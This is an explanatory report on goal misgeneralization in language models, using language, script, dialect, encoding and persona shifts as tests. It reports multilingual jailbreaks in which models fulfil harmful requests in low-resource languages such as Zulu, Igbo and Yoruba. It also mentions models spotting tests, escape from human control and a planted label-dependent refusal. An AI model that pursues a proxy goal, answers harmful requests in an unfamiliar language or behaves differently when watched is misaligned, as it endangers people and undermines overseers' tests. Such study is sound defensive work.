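# Language, dialect, encoding and persona shifts as tests of goal misgeneralization

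## What is goal misgeneralization, and why is it hard to study in language models?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system learns the wrong goal but training appears to have succeeded, because the system does what its developers wanted on inputs like those it was trained on. When conditions change, the system remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers first demonstrated this failure in simple video games around 2021. It has since become a concern for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers can show a model good behaviour in only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use it.

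This change of conditions is called distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it later receives. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that some shift is unavoidable, because developers give language models their final training on a curated set of tasks that always differs from real use. A good average score can also hide failures. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a driving model trained to imitate people, which can improve its average score by predicting routine manoeuvres more accurately while responding less safely to rare hazards.

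### CoinRun

Under a shift, a system may fail because it cannot understand or do the task in the new conditions. This is a capability failure. Goal misgeneralization looks different, and the standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for desirable actions, to train agents on a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

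The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the proxy goal "move right". A proxy goal is an unintended goal that produces the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The agent picked up some coins on its way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with an invisible coin and got nearly the same scores, so the agent was hitting those coins by accident.

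The agent's behaviour fitted "go to the wall" as well as "move right". To test which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Two components of the same agent had learned different proxies, which is a reason to be cautious about describing a trained system as having a single goal.

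Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it far more often. This remedy requires knowing in advance which feature needs to vary.

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They consider these conditions weak, since nearly every realistic task meets them. Whether a system then learns the proxy depends mostly on its inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. These biases are hard to predict. In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement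 Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents usually favoured shape.

The distinction between the two failures matters for safety. An incompetent system causes accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### The definition, step by step

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, so they begin with a function that maps inputs to outputs and a score that measures how well it does on the training data. Two settings of the function's parameters can both score well in training but behave differently on later inputs. Inductive biases and chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, determine which one training produces. The definition so far covers any failure to generalize, not just goal misgeneralization.

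Two further terms pick out the failures that involve goals. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training, is enough to make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any tuning, it already amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when a model that did well in training meets a new setting and

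1. its capabilities there include those that the intended goal requires,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition is stricter than the definition of Langosco and colleagues, which requires only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. The difference matters when the shift is a change of language, because a model may misbehave in an unfamiliar language only because it understands it poorly. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. They also state that a model need not represent a goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

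One of their cases shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully avoided obstacles while following that partner and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards.

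The definition also covers cases with no clean division between training and testing. In another experiment, an agent learned continuously while cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. Everything the agent had experienced so far counts as training, and the present moment counts as the test. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned restraint. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the trees died out permanently.

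Goal misgeneralization also doesn't require reinforcement learning, as Shah and colleagues showed with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. The prompt had instructed it to answer once it knew all the variables. Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", which matches the intended goal on all ten examples.

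Gopher's behaviour fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, although it is fair to object that it looks more like a blunder than a goal. Gopher could add 6 and 2, since it went on to do so, and the definition requires only that a task description fit the behaviour. Most of the research on language models uses "goal" in this minimal sense. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

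### Why training data cannot settle which goal a model learned

The same ambiguity underlies all these cases, and Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a toy numerical example. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from her past choices. It scores each flight as *c* × cost + *s* × stops + *n* × night, where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and looks for weights that give her chosen flights the highest scores. In both training examples, Alice took the only non-stop flight on offer, so any weights that satisfy *s* ≤ 3*c*, *s* ≤ *n* − *c* and *s* ≤ *n* + *c* fit her choices. Alice dislikes cost, stops and flying at night, and her real weights (*c*, *s*, *n*) of (−1, −5, −3) satisfy all three inequalities. So do the weights (1, −5, 2), which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant with the second set of weights reproduces every choice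 in the training data but then books the worst of the new flights available.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and call it goal-environment ambiguity. Suppose developers train an agent on objective *U*, and let *V* be some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between them if *U* and *V* have exactly the same optimal policies, or rules for choosing actions, in every condition that training covers. An agent that optimally pursues *V* then gets the highest possible score throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if *V* departs substantially from *U* in some condition outside training, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, then it may output one that misgeneralizes.

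The word "may" means that the result establishes a possibility but gives no probability, and real training methods favour some solutions over others. Which solution they favour can depend on something other than the ambiguous data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had language models choose ships for trading runs and fine-tuned them on examples in which obeying a charter of rules and maximizing profit always led to the same choice. Before fine-tuning, one model had trained on documents about dispatchers who obey the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. When the two goals later required different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. As in CoinRun, a few unambiguous examples outweighed much of the other training. When the researchers replaced 2%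 of the first model's fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, its rate of following the charter fell to 13%.

### What a language model's values are and where they come from

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other material, much of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which for a chatbot typically pairs instructions with good responses. Next, reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from automatically checking the answer.

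In this research, a "value" is a disposition that researchers infer from behaviour, and the word implies nothing about inner experience. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) measures values by asking a model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and sampling five answers to each. It defines the model's value on a topic as the average probability that an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on it. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning set most of the values, often very early. The preference training that followed changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. The paper did not examine what pretraining contributes.

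Earlier training stages can have lasting effects, at least in small systems. Brown and Young trained maze agents to seek one object and then another, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. They measured these preferences from behaviour alone, by offering each agent pairs of objects and recording which it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, which is the kind of regularity that makes it useful to speak of an agent's values.

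Asking a model about its values is a poor way to learn how it will act. Baines and colleagues' two charter-trained models, one trained with the 2% of conflicting examples and one without, endorsed the charter in conversation at roughly equal rates but chose very different ships. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a matter of behavioural tendencies, which have to carry over from training situations to real-world ones.

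### The shifts that nobody can run

These problems are hard to manage because developers cannot try out the most worrying new conditions beforehand, whereas CoinRun's designers could. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose an AI system will one day have a real opportunity to escape human control, and safety depends on it declining. Testing whether it declines means giving it the opportunity, and after a failure there may be no second attempt. Other conditions are out of reach for practical reasons. Nobody can collect data today on how a model would act if it were much more intelligent, or train it on large numbers of tasks that each take months.

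A capable model may recognize that a staged temptation is fake, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often.

Labels are another obstacle, since a test needs someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, "say what is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the data equally well. The two goals lead to different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, so the engineer's labels can't show which goal the model learned.

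It is often unclear what a language model's training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early chat model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues considered this a possible case of goal misgeneralization, in which the model had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred such advice. If so, the fault was in the feedback, a problem that alignment researchers call specification gaming and that needs a different remedy.

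Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes they can control. Carlsmith suggests studying, on safe inputs, transitions that resemble the dangerous one. Barzdukas and colleagues argue for clean demonstrations under simplified conditions, and built one from multiple-choice questions that were identical except for a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first taught a small model two ways of responding, each of which answered under one label and refused under the other. They then rewarded correct answers under label A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under A and fell from 40% to zero under B, because the model now refused. The questions were the same, so lost ability cannot explain the result. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, the experiment shows that such a failure can exist, but not that ordinary training produces it.

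This is a structured shift, meaning that researchers know which feature has changed and can vary it while holding the rest as fixed as possible. Language, script, dialect, encoding, format and persona are natural features to vary in a language model. For example, a researcher can easily and safely translate a request for help with a burglary into another language, and the model should still refuse. Whether such a change fairly tests a model's values, and how much it reveals about higher-stakes conditions, are separate questions.

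## What makes a change of language or style a fair test of values?

Translating a request tests a model's values fairly only if the translation changes nothing that should affect the answer. To make this precise, write a prompt as content *c* in a surface form *r*. The content is what the user asks for, such as instructions for a burglary. The surface form is how the user expresses it, for example in English or in Swahili. Let *b*(*c*, *r*) be the probability that the model refuses. If developers want refusal to depend on content alone, then for every request *c* and every pair of forms *r* and *r*′ the model should satisfy

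*b*(*c*, *r*) = *b*(*c*, *r*′).

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the general version in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. For an input *X* and a feature *Z* that should not influence the prediction, they write *X*(*z*) for what the input would have been if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. They call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant when replacing one value of *Z* with another never changes its output, so that *f*(*X*(*z*)) and *f*(*X*(*z*′)) are equal for every pair of values *z* and *z*′. In one of their examples, a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks that a sentiment detector gives the same result.

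The condition applies to each request separately, so equal averages are not enough. A model could refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 90 in Swahili while answering a different ten in each language. Ordinary data contains only one version of each text, and Veitch and colleagues point out that researchers can then check only for statistical patterns that invariance would imply. Translation supplies a second version, but the analyst must still judge for each problem which features are irrelevant, including whether language should matter.

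### The invariance test

An invariance test trains a model in one surface form, presents the same content in another and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the same idea for images. A model learns to name shapes from red and blue examples and then has to name green shapes. The paper calls this an unseen data shift and requires at least two colours in training, because a model that has seen only one has had no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant.

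Safety training that used only English examples would not meet that requirement. If the resulting model answered harmful requests in Zulu, its behavior would be consistent with its safety training. Most low-resource languages are probably closer to what Wiles and colleagues call low-data drift, in which some values of a feature appear in training but very rarely.

When a model refuses a burglary request in English and answers it in another language, call it B, the failure has at least three possible explanations:

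- The model has learned a proxy goal, such as "refuse harmful requests in English" or "refuse when certain English words appear".
- The model has a habit of refusing that its training never extended to B. It pursues no different aim there.
- The model is confused, and does not understand B well enough to see what the user wants.

The original pair of prompts cannot separate these three explanations, but further tests could. If the model is reacting to English danger words, then putting one into the request in B should bring the refusal back. The model should also refuse harmless English questions that contain such words, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. If the model is confused, it should also have trouble with harmless requests in B.

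Passing the test does not show which goal a model has learned. The model may have learned to refuse whatever its human raters would have disliked. That rule doesn't depend on language either, so translation cannot distinguish it from the intended goal.

### The cue-conflict test

A cue-conflict test can show which of two rules a model has learned. Researchers train the model on examples where an incidental cue and the intended reason for a behaviour coincide, then separate the two in the test. In CoinRun, the cue was the end of the level and the reason was the coin. Wiles and colleagues describe the equivalent for images, where shape and colour go together in training and vary independently in the test.

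Suppose that every harmful request in a training set is in English and every harmless one is in French, and that the model learns to refuse the harmful ones. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse English requests" then fit the data equally well. Harmful requests in French and harmless requests in English, which are missing from the training set, can test which rule the model learned.

| Harmful request in French | Harmless request in English | Rule that fits the behaviour |
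|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Refuse if the request is harmful |
| Answers | Refuses | Refuse if the request is in English |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuse if either is true |
| Answers | Answers | Refuse only if both are true |

The harmless English request is especially useful because misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why a model fluent in English would refuse to give a soup recipe. A model that answers a harmful French request, by contrast, may have misunderstood it.

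A cue-conflict test can distinguish only between rules that the researchers thought of. If the French examples were also shorter or more polite, the model may have learned to respond to length or politeness instead of language. The test also requires control over training, so outsiders cannot run it on a finished commercial model, but anyone with a translator can run the second half of an invariance test. Most evidence on deployed models therefore comes from comparing their behaviour across languages, without knowing exactly what their training covered.

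### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

A change of conditions reveals a proxy goal only if the proxy and the intended goal then require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a definition. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to go to the cheese, and the proxy is to go to the corner.

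They call each maze a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than *C*. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of levels are *C*-distinguishing in training, and a larger share β are in deployment. The remaining levels in both are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1.

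In a language model, a level can be one request in one language. Suppose the true goal is "refuse harmful requests and answer the rest", and the proxy is "refuse harmful requests in English and answer everything else". English requests and harmless requests in any language are non-distinguishing, because both goals call for the same response. Only harmful requests in other languages distinguish the goals, so a fair test needs those, with harmless ones as a control.

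Training can miss the difference. Suppose, for example, that 2 of 1,000 training requests are harmful and not in English, so α is 0.002, and that each correct response scores 1 and each wrong one 0. A model that perfectly follows the proxy averages 0.998 in training. If half of the requests after deployment are harmful and not in English, its average falls to 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general point for scores between 0 and 1. Assume training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy and does badly after deployment. Like the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues, this theorem does not give the probability of failure.

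A model can pass on a distinguishing level and still have the proxy goal, because the definition requires only that some of the proxy's optimal policies fail there. For example, a proxy might reward refusing harmful requests in English and give the same reward for any response in other languages. Some of its optimal policies refuse harmful requests in Swahili and others answer them. Harmful Swahili requests are therefore distinguishing levels, but a particular model with this proxy might refuse all of them by luck.

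As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent trained almost perfectly against an ideal version of such an adversary does nearly as well as possible after any shift within the same set of levels. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

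The proof assumes that once developers have found the distinguishing situations, they can train in them and score behaviour there correctly. Developers can often do both with a change of language, but they can do neither with a real opportunity to escape human control.

### What changes along with the surface form

Every real change of form also changes something else. The six kinds of shift differ in what else they change and in how gradually an experimenter can introduce them.

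| Shift | What changes | What can stay fixed | What else tends to change | How finely it can vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Words and grammar | The action requested, if the translation is good | The country and culture the model infers, its comprehension and often the script | Coarsely, although a prompt can mix two languages |
| Script | The characters, as when Hindi appears in Latin letters | Language and wording | How familiar the spelling is and how the model divides the text into units | By the share of words in the new script |
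| Dialect | Vocabulary, grammar and spelling within one language | The writer's intent, if the paraphrase is good | Tone and the race, class, region or education the model infers | Feature by feature |
| Encoding | The string, as when a cipher replaces each letter | The content exactly, since decoding recovers it | Difficulty, and the suggestion that the user has something to hide | Very finely, for example by the share of letters replaced |
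| Format | Layout or framing, such as an essay question or a computer-readable form | Most of the wording | The kind of task and answer that seem appropriate | One element at a time |
| Persona | The character the model plays or the person it addresses | The request itself | Facts that may properly affect the answer, such as the user's age or job | Coarsely, with no natural scale |

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured some of these side effects in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help, and recorded whether the model used a tool to fetch the page. The models fetched it for 46.9% of requests in English and for an average of 67.4% across six other languages.

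Among four commercial models, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, a Nigerian language. As a control, the researchers translated the Igbo requests back into English before giving them to the models, and the rate was still 50.0%. About a third of the increase therefore remained when the models saw only English, most likely because translation had changed the wording, perhaps making some requests sound milder. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check for preserved meaning and harmful intent, the average increase across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points, so poor translation explains only part of it.

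Changing the script alone had a large effect. When Nawal and colleagues rewrote the Hindi requests in Latin letters, the commercial models' average rate rose from 43.4% to 69.7%. For Chinese it rose from 43.9% to 74.4%. A comparison between English and Hindi in its usual script changes both language and script, and these results suggest that the two changes can have opposite effects.

The main side effect of changing the dialect is that it changes what the model infers about the writer. Sociolinguists have long studied these inferences in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers' characters. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted the technique to language models by measuring which traits they associate with texts in African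 American English and in Standard American English. It used pairs of texts with the same meaning, which give more control, as well as unrelated tweets, which also reflect real differences in what people write about in each dialect.

The unmatched design is vulnerable to omitted variable bias. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) explain in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that two collections of text may differ in ways the text does not record, such as who wrote or labelled it. A language model also reduces text to a numerical representation, which loses some information that a human reader would notice. Adjusting only for the differences the representation captures can therefore overestimate how well the model will perform on the new collection. Rewriting the same request in two forms avoids the difference in authorship but introduces the habits of whoever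 does the rewriting.

More recent studies often use another model for this. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used two GPT models to rewrite consumers' complaints in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three social classes, with instructions to preserve every fact. Each GPT model then judged its own rewrites, so a difference between the two models' decisions could come from the judging or the rewriting. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) started with 260 pairs of sentences in African American and standard English and used a language model to produce versions in two Nigerian varieties, which two native speakers checked. The paper acknowledges that such sentences reflect what a model has learned about a dialect, which may differ from how people use it.

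The way researchers ask for a judgement can also affect how much bias they find. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 stereotypical traits. The models showed more bias when they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when they rated each one separately.

A model should still not refuse a burglary request in one dialect and grant it in another, since the writer's class or race should not affect the answer. But a model that does this may be applying a stereotype about the writer, and training it on more refusals in that dialect might not remove the stereotype.

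### When behaviour should change with language

For many requests, giving the same answer in every language would be a mistake. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) separate universal knowledge, such as the percentage of the human body that is water, from culturally adaptive knowledge, such as the emergency telephone number. They think a model should not answer "911" in every language.

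They also tested four methods of making a model's internal processing of different languages more alike, using a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and six languages besides English. All four methods improved average accuracy on academic questions, by up to 2.3 points, but reduced it on questions about local culture with place names removed. The method with the largest cultural loss gained 1.9 points on the academic questions and lost 3.4 on the cultural ones. A developer who treated every difference between languages as a fault would make this kind of loss more likely.

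Yet language is an unreliable guide to where someone lives. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about 60 legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese responses. American and Chinese models showed the same tendency. A Chinese speaker in Germany would often get advice about the wrong legal system. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state which place its answer covers. They do not claim to have isolated the effect of language, because translation changes the wording and companies may add hidden instructions for particular regions.

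The same problem arises with moral and political opinions. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) treated a prompt in Danish as if it came from a Dane and tested, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, whether models that are better at a language also reflect its speakers' values better. They told each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, rather than give its own opinion, and compared the imagined share in favour with results from international surveys of values.

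In the Gemma models, better language ability went with closer agreement in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive for English, not statistically significant for Danish and Portuguese, and negative for Dutch. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of this field, concludes that researchers should evaluate the two abilities separately. Researchers testing values in Danish therefore can't assume that a model fluent in Danish has picked up Danish attitudes, or that any difference from its English answers reflects those attitudes.

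In the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, the strongest predictor of agreement was how consistently a model answered when asked the same question repeatedly. The models, which are now several generations old, were less consistent than repeated samples of human respondents, particularly outside English. In any invariance test, an unstable model will appear to change its values between languages even if language has no effect. Researchers therefore need to know how much a model's answers vary within one language before they interpret a difference between two.

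A small change to the formal condition allows for legitimate variation. Let *s* be the user's situation, including the country and its laws, and suppose that the intended behaviour depends on *c* and *s*. If the prompt leaves *s* out, the language is weak evidence about it, and the model may reasonably guess or ask. If the prompt states *s*, the language should make no further difference to the substance of the answer:

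*b*(*c*, *s*, *r*) = *b*(*c*, *s*, *r*′).

Here *b* can stand for the probability of any particular answer, as well as of refusal. A user who says they are in Munich and asks for the emergency number should get 112 in German, Turkish or English. Requests about alcohol, gambling or abortion also need a stated location, because the law on them differs between countries. Burglary is a simpler test, because a model should refuse to help with it everywhere.

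Developers sometimes state what localization may change. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to preserving the substance and balance of the facts when it adapts products such as ChatGPT to a country, though language or tone may change. If the law requires an omission, the model should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, likewise says that localization must not override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law.

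With such a rule, a researcher can classify differences between answers in different languages. A warmer tone in Portuguese is permitted, but omitting evidence that the English answer includes is a failure unless a law requires it. Researchers can't identify misgeneralization without a stated intended behaviour, because misgeneralization is defined as behaviour that departs from the intended goal.

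### Correcting for what the model did not understand

Even when the intended behaviour is clear, a model may fail to refuse a request because it doesn't understand it. An invented example shows how to estimate this effect. In English, a model understands 98% of harmful requests and refuses 95% of all harmful requests. In language B, it understands 70% and refuses 60% of the total, so its refusal rate is 35 points lower.

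Let *u* be the share of requests that the model understands, *q* its refusal rate on those, and *m* its refusal rate on the rest. The overall refusal rate is

*R* = *uq* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

If the model refuses only what it understands (*m* = 0) and *q* is the same in both languages, the English figures give *q* = 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.97. The predicted refusal rate in B is 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 0.68. Poor comprehension would then account for about 27 of the 35 points, leaving about 8 unexplained.

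The assumption that *m* = 0 is doubtful. Nawal and colleagues asked models to summarize each request in English and label it harmful or safe. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the aim of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% of Igbo ones, yet they labelled 33% of the Igbo requests harmful. They recognized harm in about 72% of the requests they understood, which accounts for only 7 of the 33 points. They must therefore have labelled roughly 29% of the requests they did not understand harmful too. They may have reacted to a familiar word or treated unfamiliar text as suspicious. Labelling a request harmful is different from refusing it, but if the model in the invented example refused 29% of the requests it did not understand, its predicted refusal rate in B would be about 76%, and the unexplained gap would double to 16 points.

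The other assumption, that *q* stays the same, could fail because the requests a model understands in B are not a random selection. Suppose a model understands 98 of 100 requests in English, refuses 95 of them and answers the other three, and that the 70 it understands in B are among those 98. If it treats each of the 70 as it does in English, it will refuse between 67 and 70 of them, depending on how many of the three exceptions are included. Selection makes little difference here because the model refuses nearly every request it understands in English. If it refused only 70 of the 98 in English, the prediction for B could be anywhere from 42% to 70% of all 100 requests, and a researcher could learn very little from the averages alone.

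Comprehension is difficult to measure. Nawal and colleagues counted a request as understood if the model's summary identified the right task and topic, even if the summary made the request sound safer. A model could therefore pass without recognizing that the request was harmful. A model that understood the request could also fail because it wrote a poor summary.

Counting refusals causes a similar problem, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. When Nawal and colleagues required the small models to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the harmless answers they examined were real refusals. In 79.2%, the model cited trouble with the language or produced nothing usable. A study that counted every harmless answer as a refusal would treat these failures at the task as evidence of the models' values.

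A safer test compares the same requests across languages and separates those the model understood from those it did not. Nawal and colleagues did this for the small models after the models had fetched the web page, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On requests the models understood in the lower-resource languages, the rate of harmful answers was 67.9% for the English versions and 71.0% for the translations. On requests they did not understand, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in translation, so the apparent improvement in safety came from incomprehension. The models still gave harmful help in that 53.7% of cases without understanding the request, probably because they could draw on the English page.

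The commercial models understood much more. In English, they identified the aim of 99.8% of harmful requests and declined to fetch the page for 60.9%. In Swahili, they identified the aim of 90.8% and declined 45.0%. The simple correction for comprehension predicts that they would decline about 55% in Swahili, 10 points more than they did. For Igbo it predicts 45%, but they declined 27%. These estimates are rough and depend on the same assumptions as the invented example, but they make it hard to attribute the whole difference to comprehension.

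Models' behaviour sometimes seems barely connected to their comprehension. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found that models understood derogatory speech better in English than in Bangla but reproduced the offensive words at the same rate, 92.83%, in both languages. A correction based on comprehension would have wrongly predicted different rates.

A gap that remains after these checks may still have a cause other than a proxy goal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers tested whether the models were failing to detect the harm by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used ten high-resource languages to find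 a direction in these activations along which harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones.

The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, including many that the models went on to answer. However, harmful requests tended to score lower in those languages, so they were less likely to reach the range associated with refusal. When Aziz and colleagues raised the scores, the models refused many more of these requests but still answered some. This resembles a habit of refusal that extends only weakly to new languages. The scores could partly reflect alarming topics rather than a judgement of harm, so the result does not prove that the models recognized that they were answering harmful requests. It does show that a model can have usable information about harm and still answer, without having learned a rule as definite as "refuse only in English".

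## Does safety training in one language carry over to others?

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, which make up very little of a model's training text. The study used 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages. GPT-4 fulfilled 1% of them in English, under 15% in each of eight languages with more training text, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. The paper's headline figure of 79% counts a request as fulfilled if GPT-4 fulfilled it in any of four low-resource languages. In Hmong, GPT-4 fulfilled 29% of the requests, but two-thirds of its replies neither helped nor refused, often because it identified the language or translated the request instead. Of the remaining Hmong replies, 86% were harmful. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023)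 also found weaker safety in low-resource languages, testing ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 315 human-translated requests.

The gap has persisted. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes it as a recurring finding that most studies attribute to uneven pretraining. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, they complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the requests in English and 57% to 83% in Yoruba, a West African language with some 47 million speakers. The amount of training text does not fully explain such differences. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25% of the Japanese requests and 29% of the Korean ones but only 3.5% of the German ones, although all three languages have plenty of text.

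Researchers cannot tell from measurements of finished models like these whether a trained behaviour transfers, meaning that it spreads to languages left out of its training. They have to do the training themselves to test this.

### Teaching a model to refuse in one language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with 12 European languages. They started with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse requests. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely. Each example paired a harmful request with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. Each language had 2,889 examples for training and 1,400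 other requests for testing.

The table gives average harmful compliance rates. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All six of these lower-resource languages have far more text online than Zulu or Hmong.

| Languages in the refusal training | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
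|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

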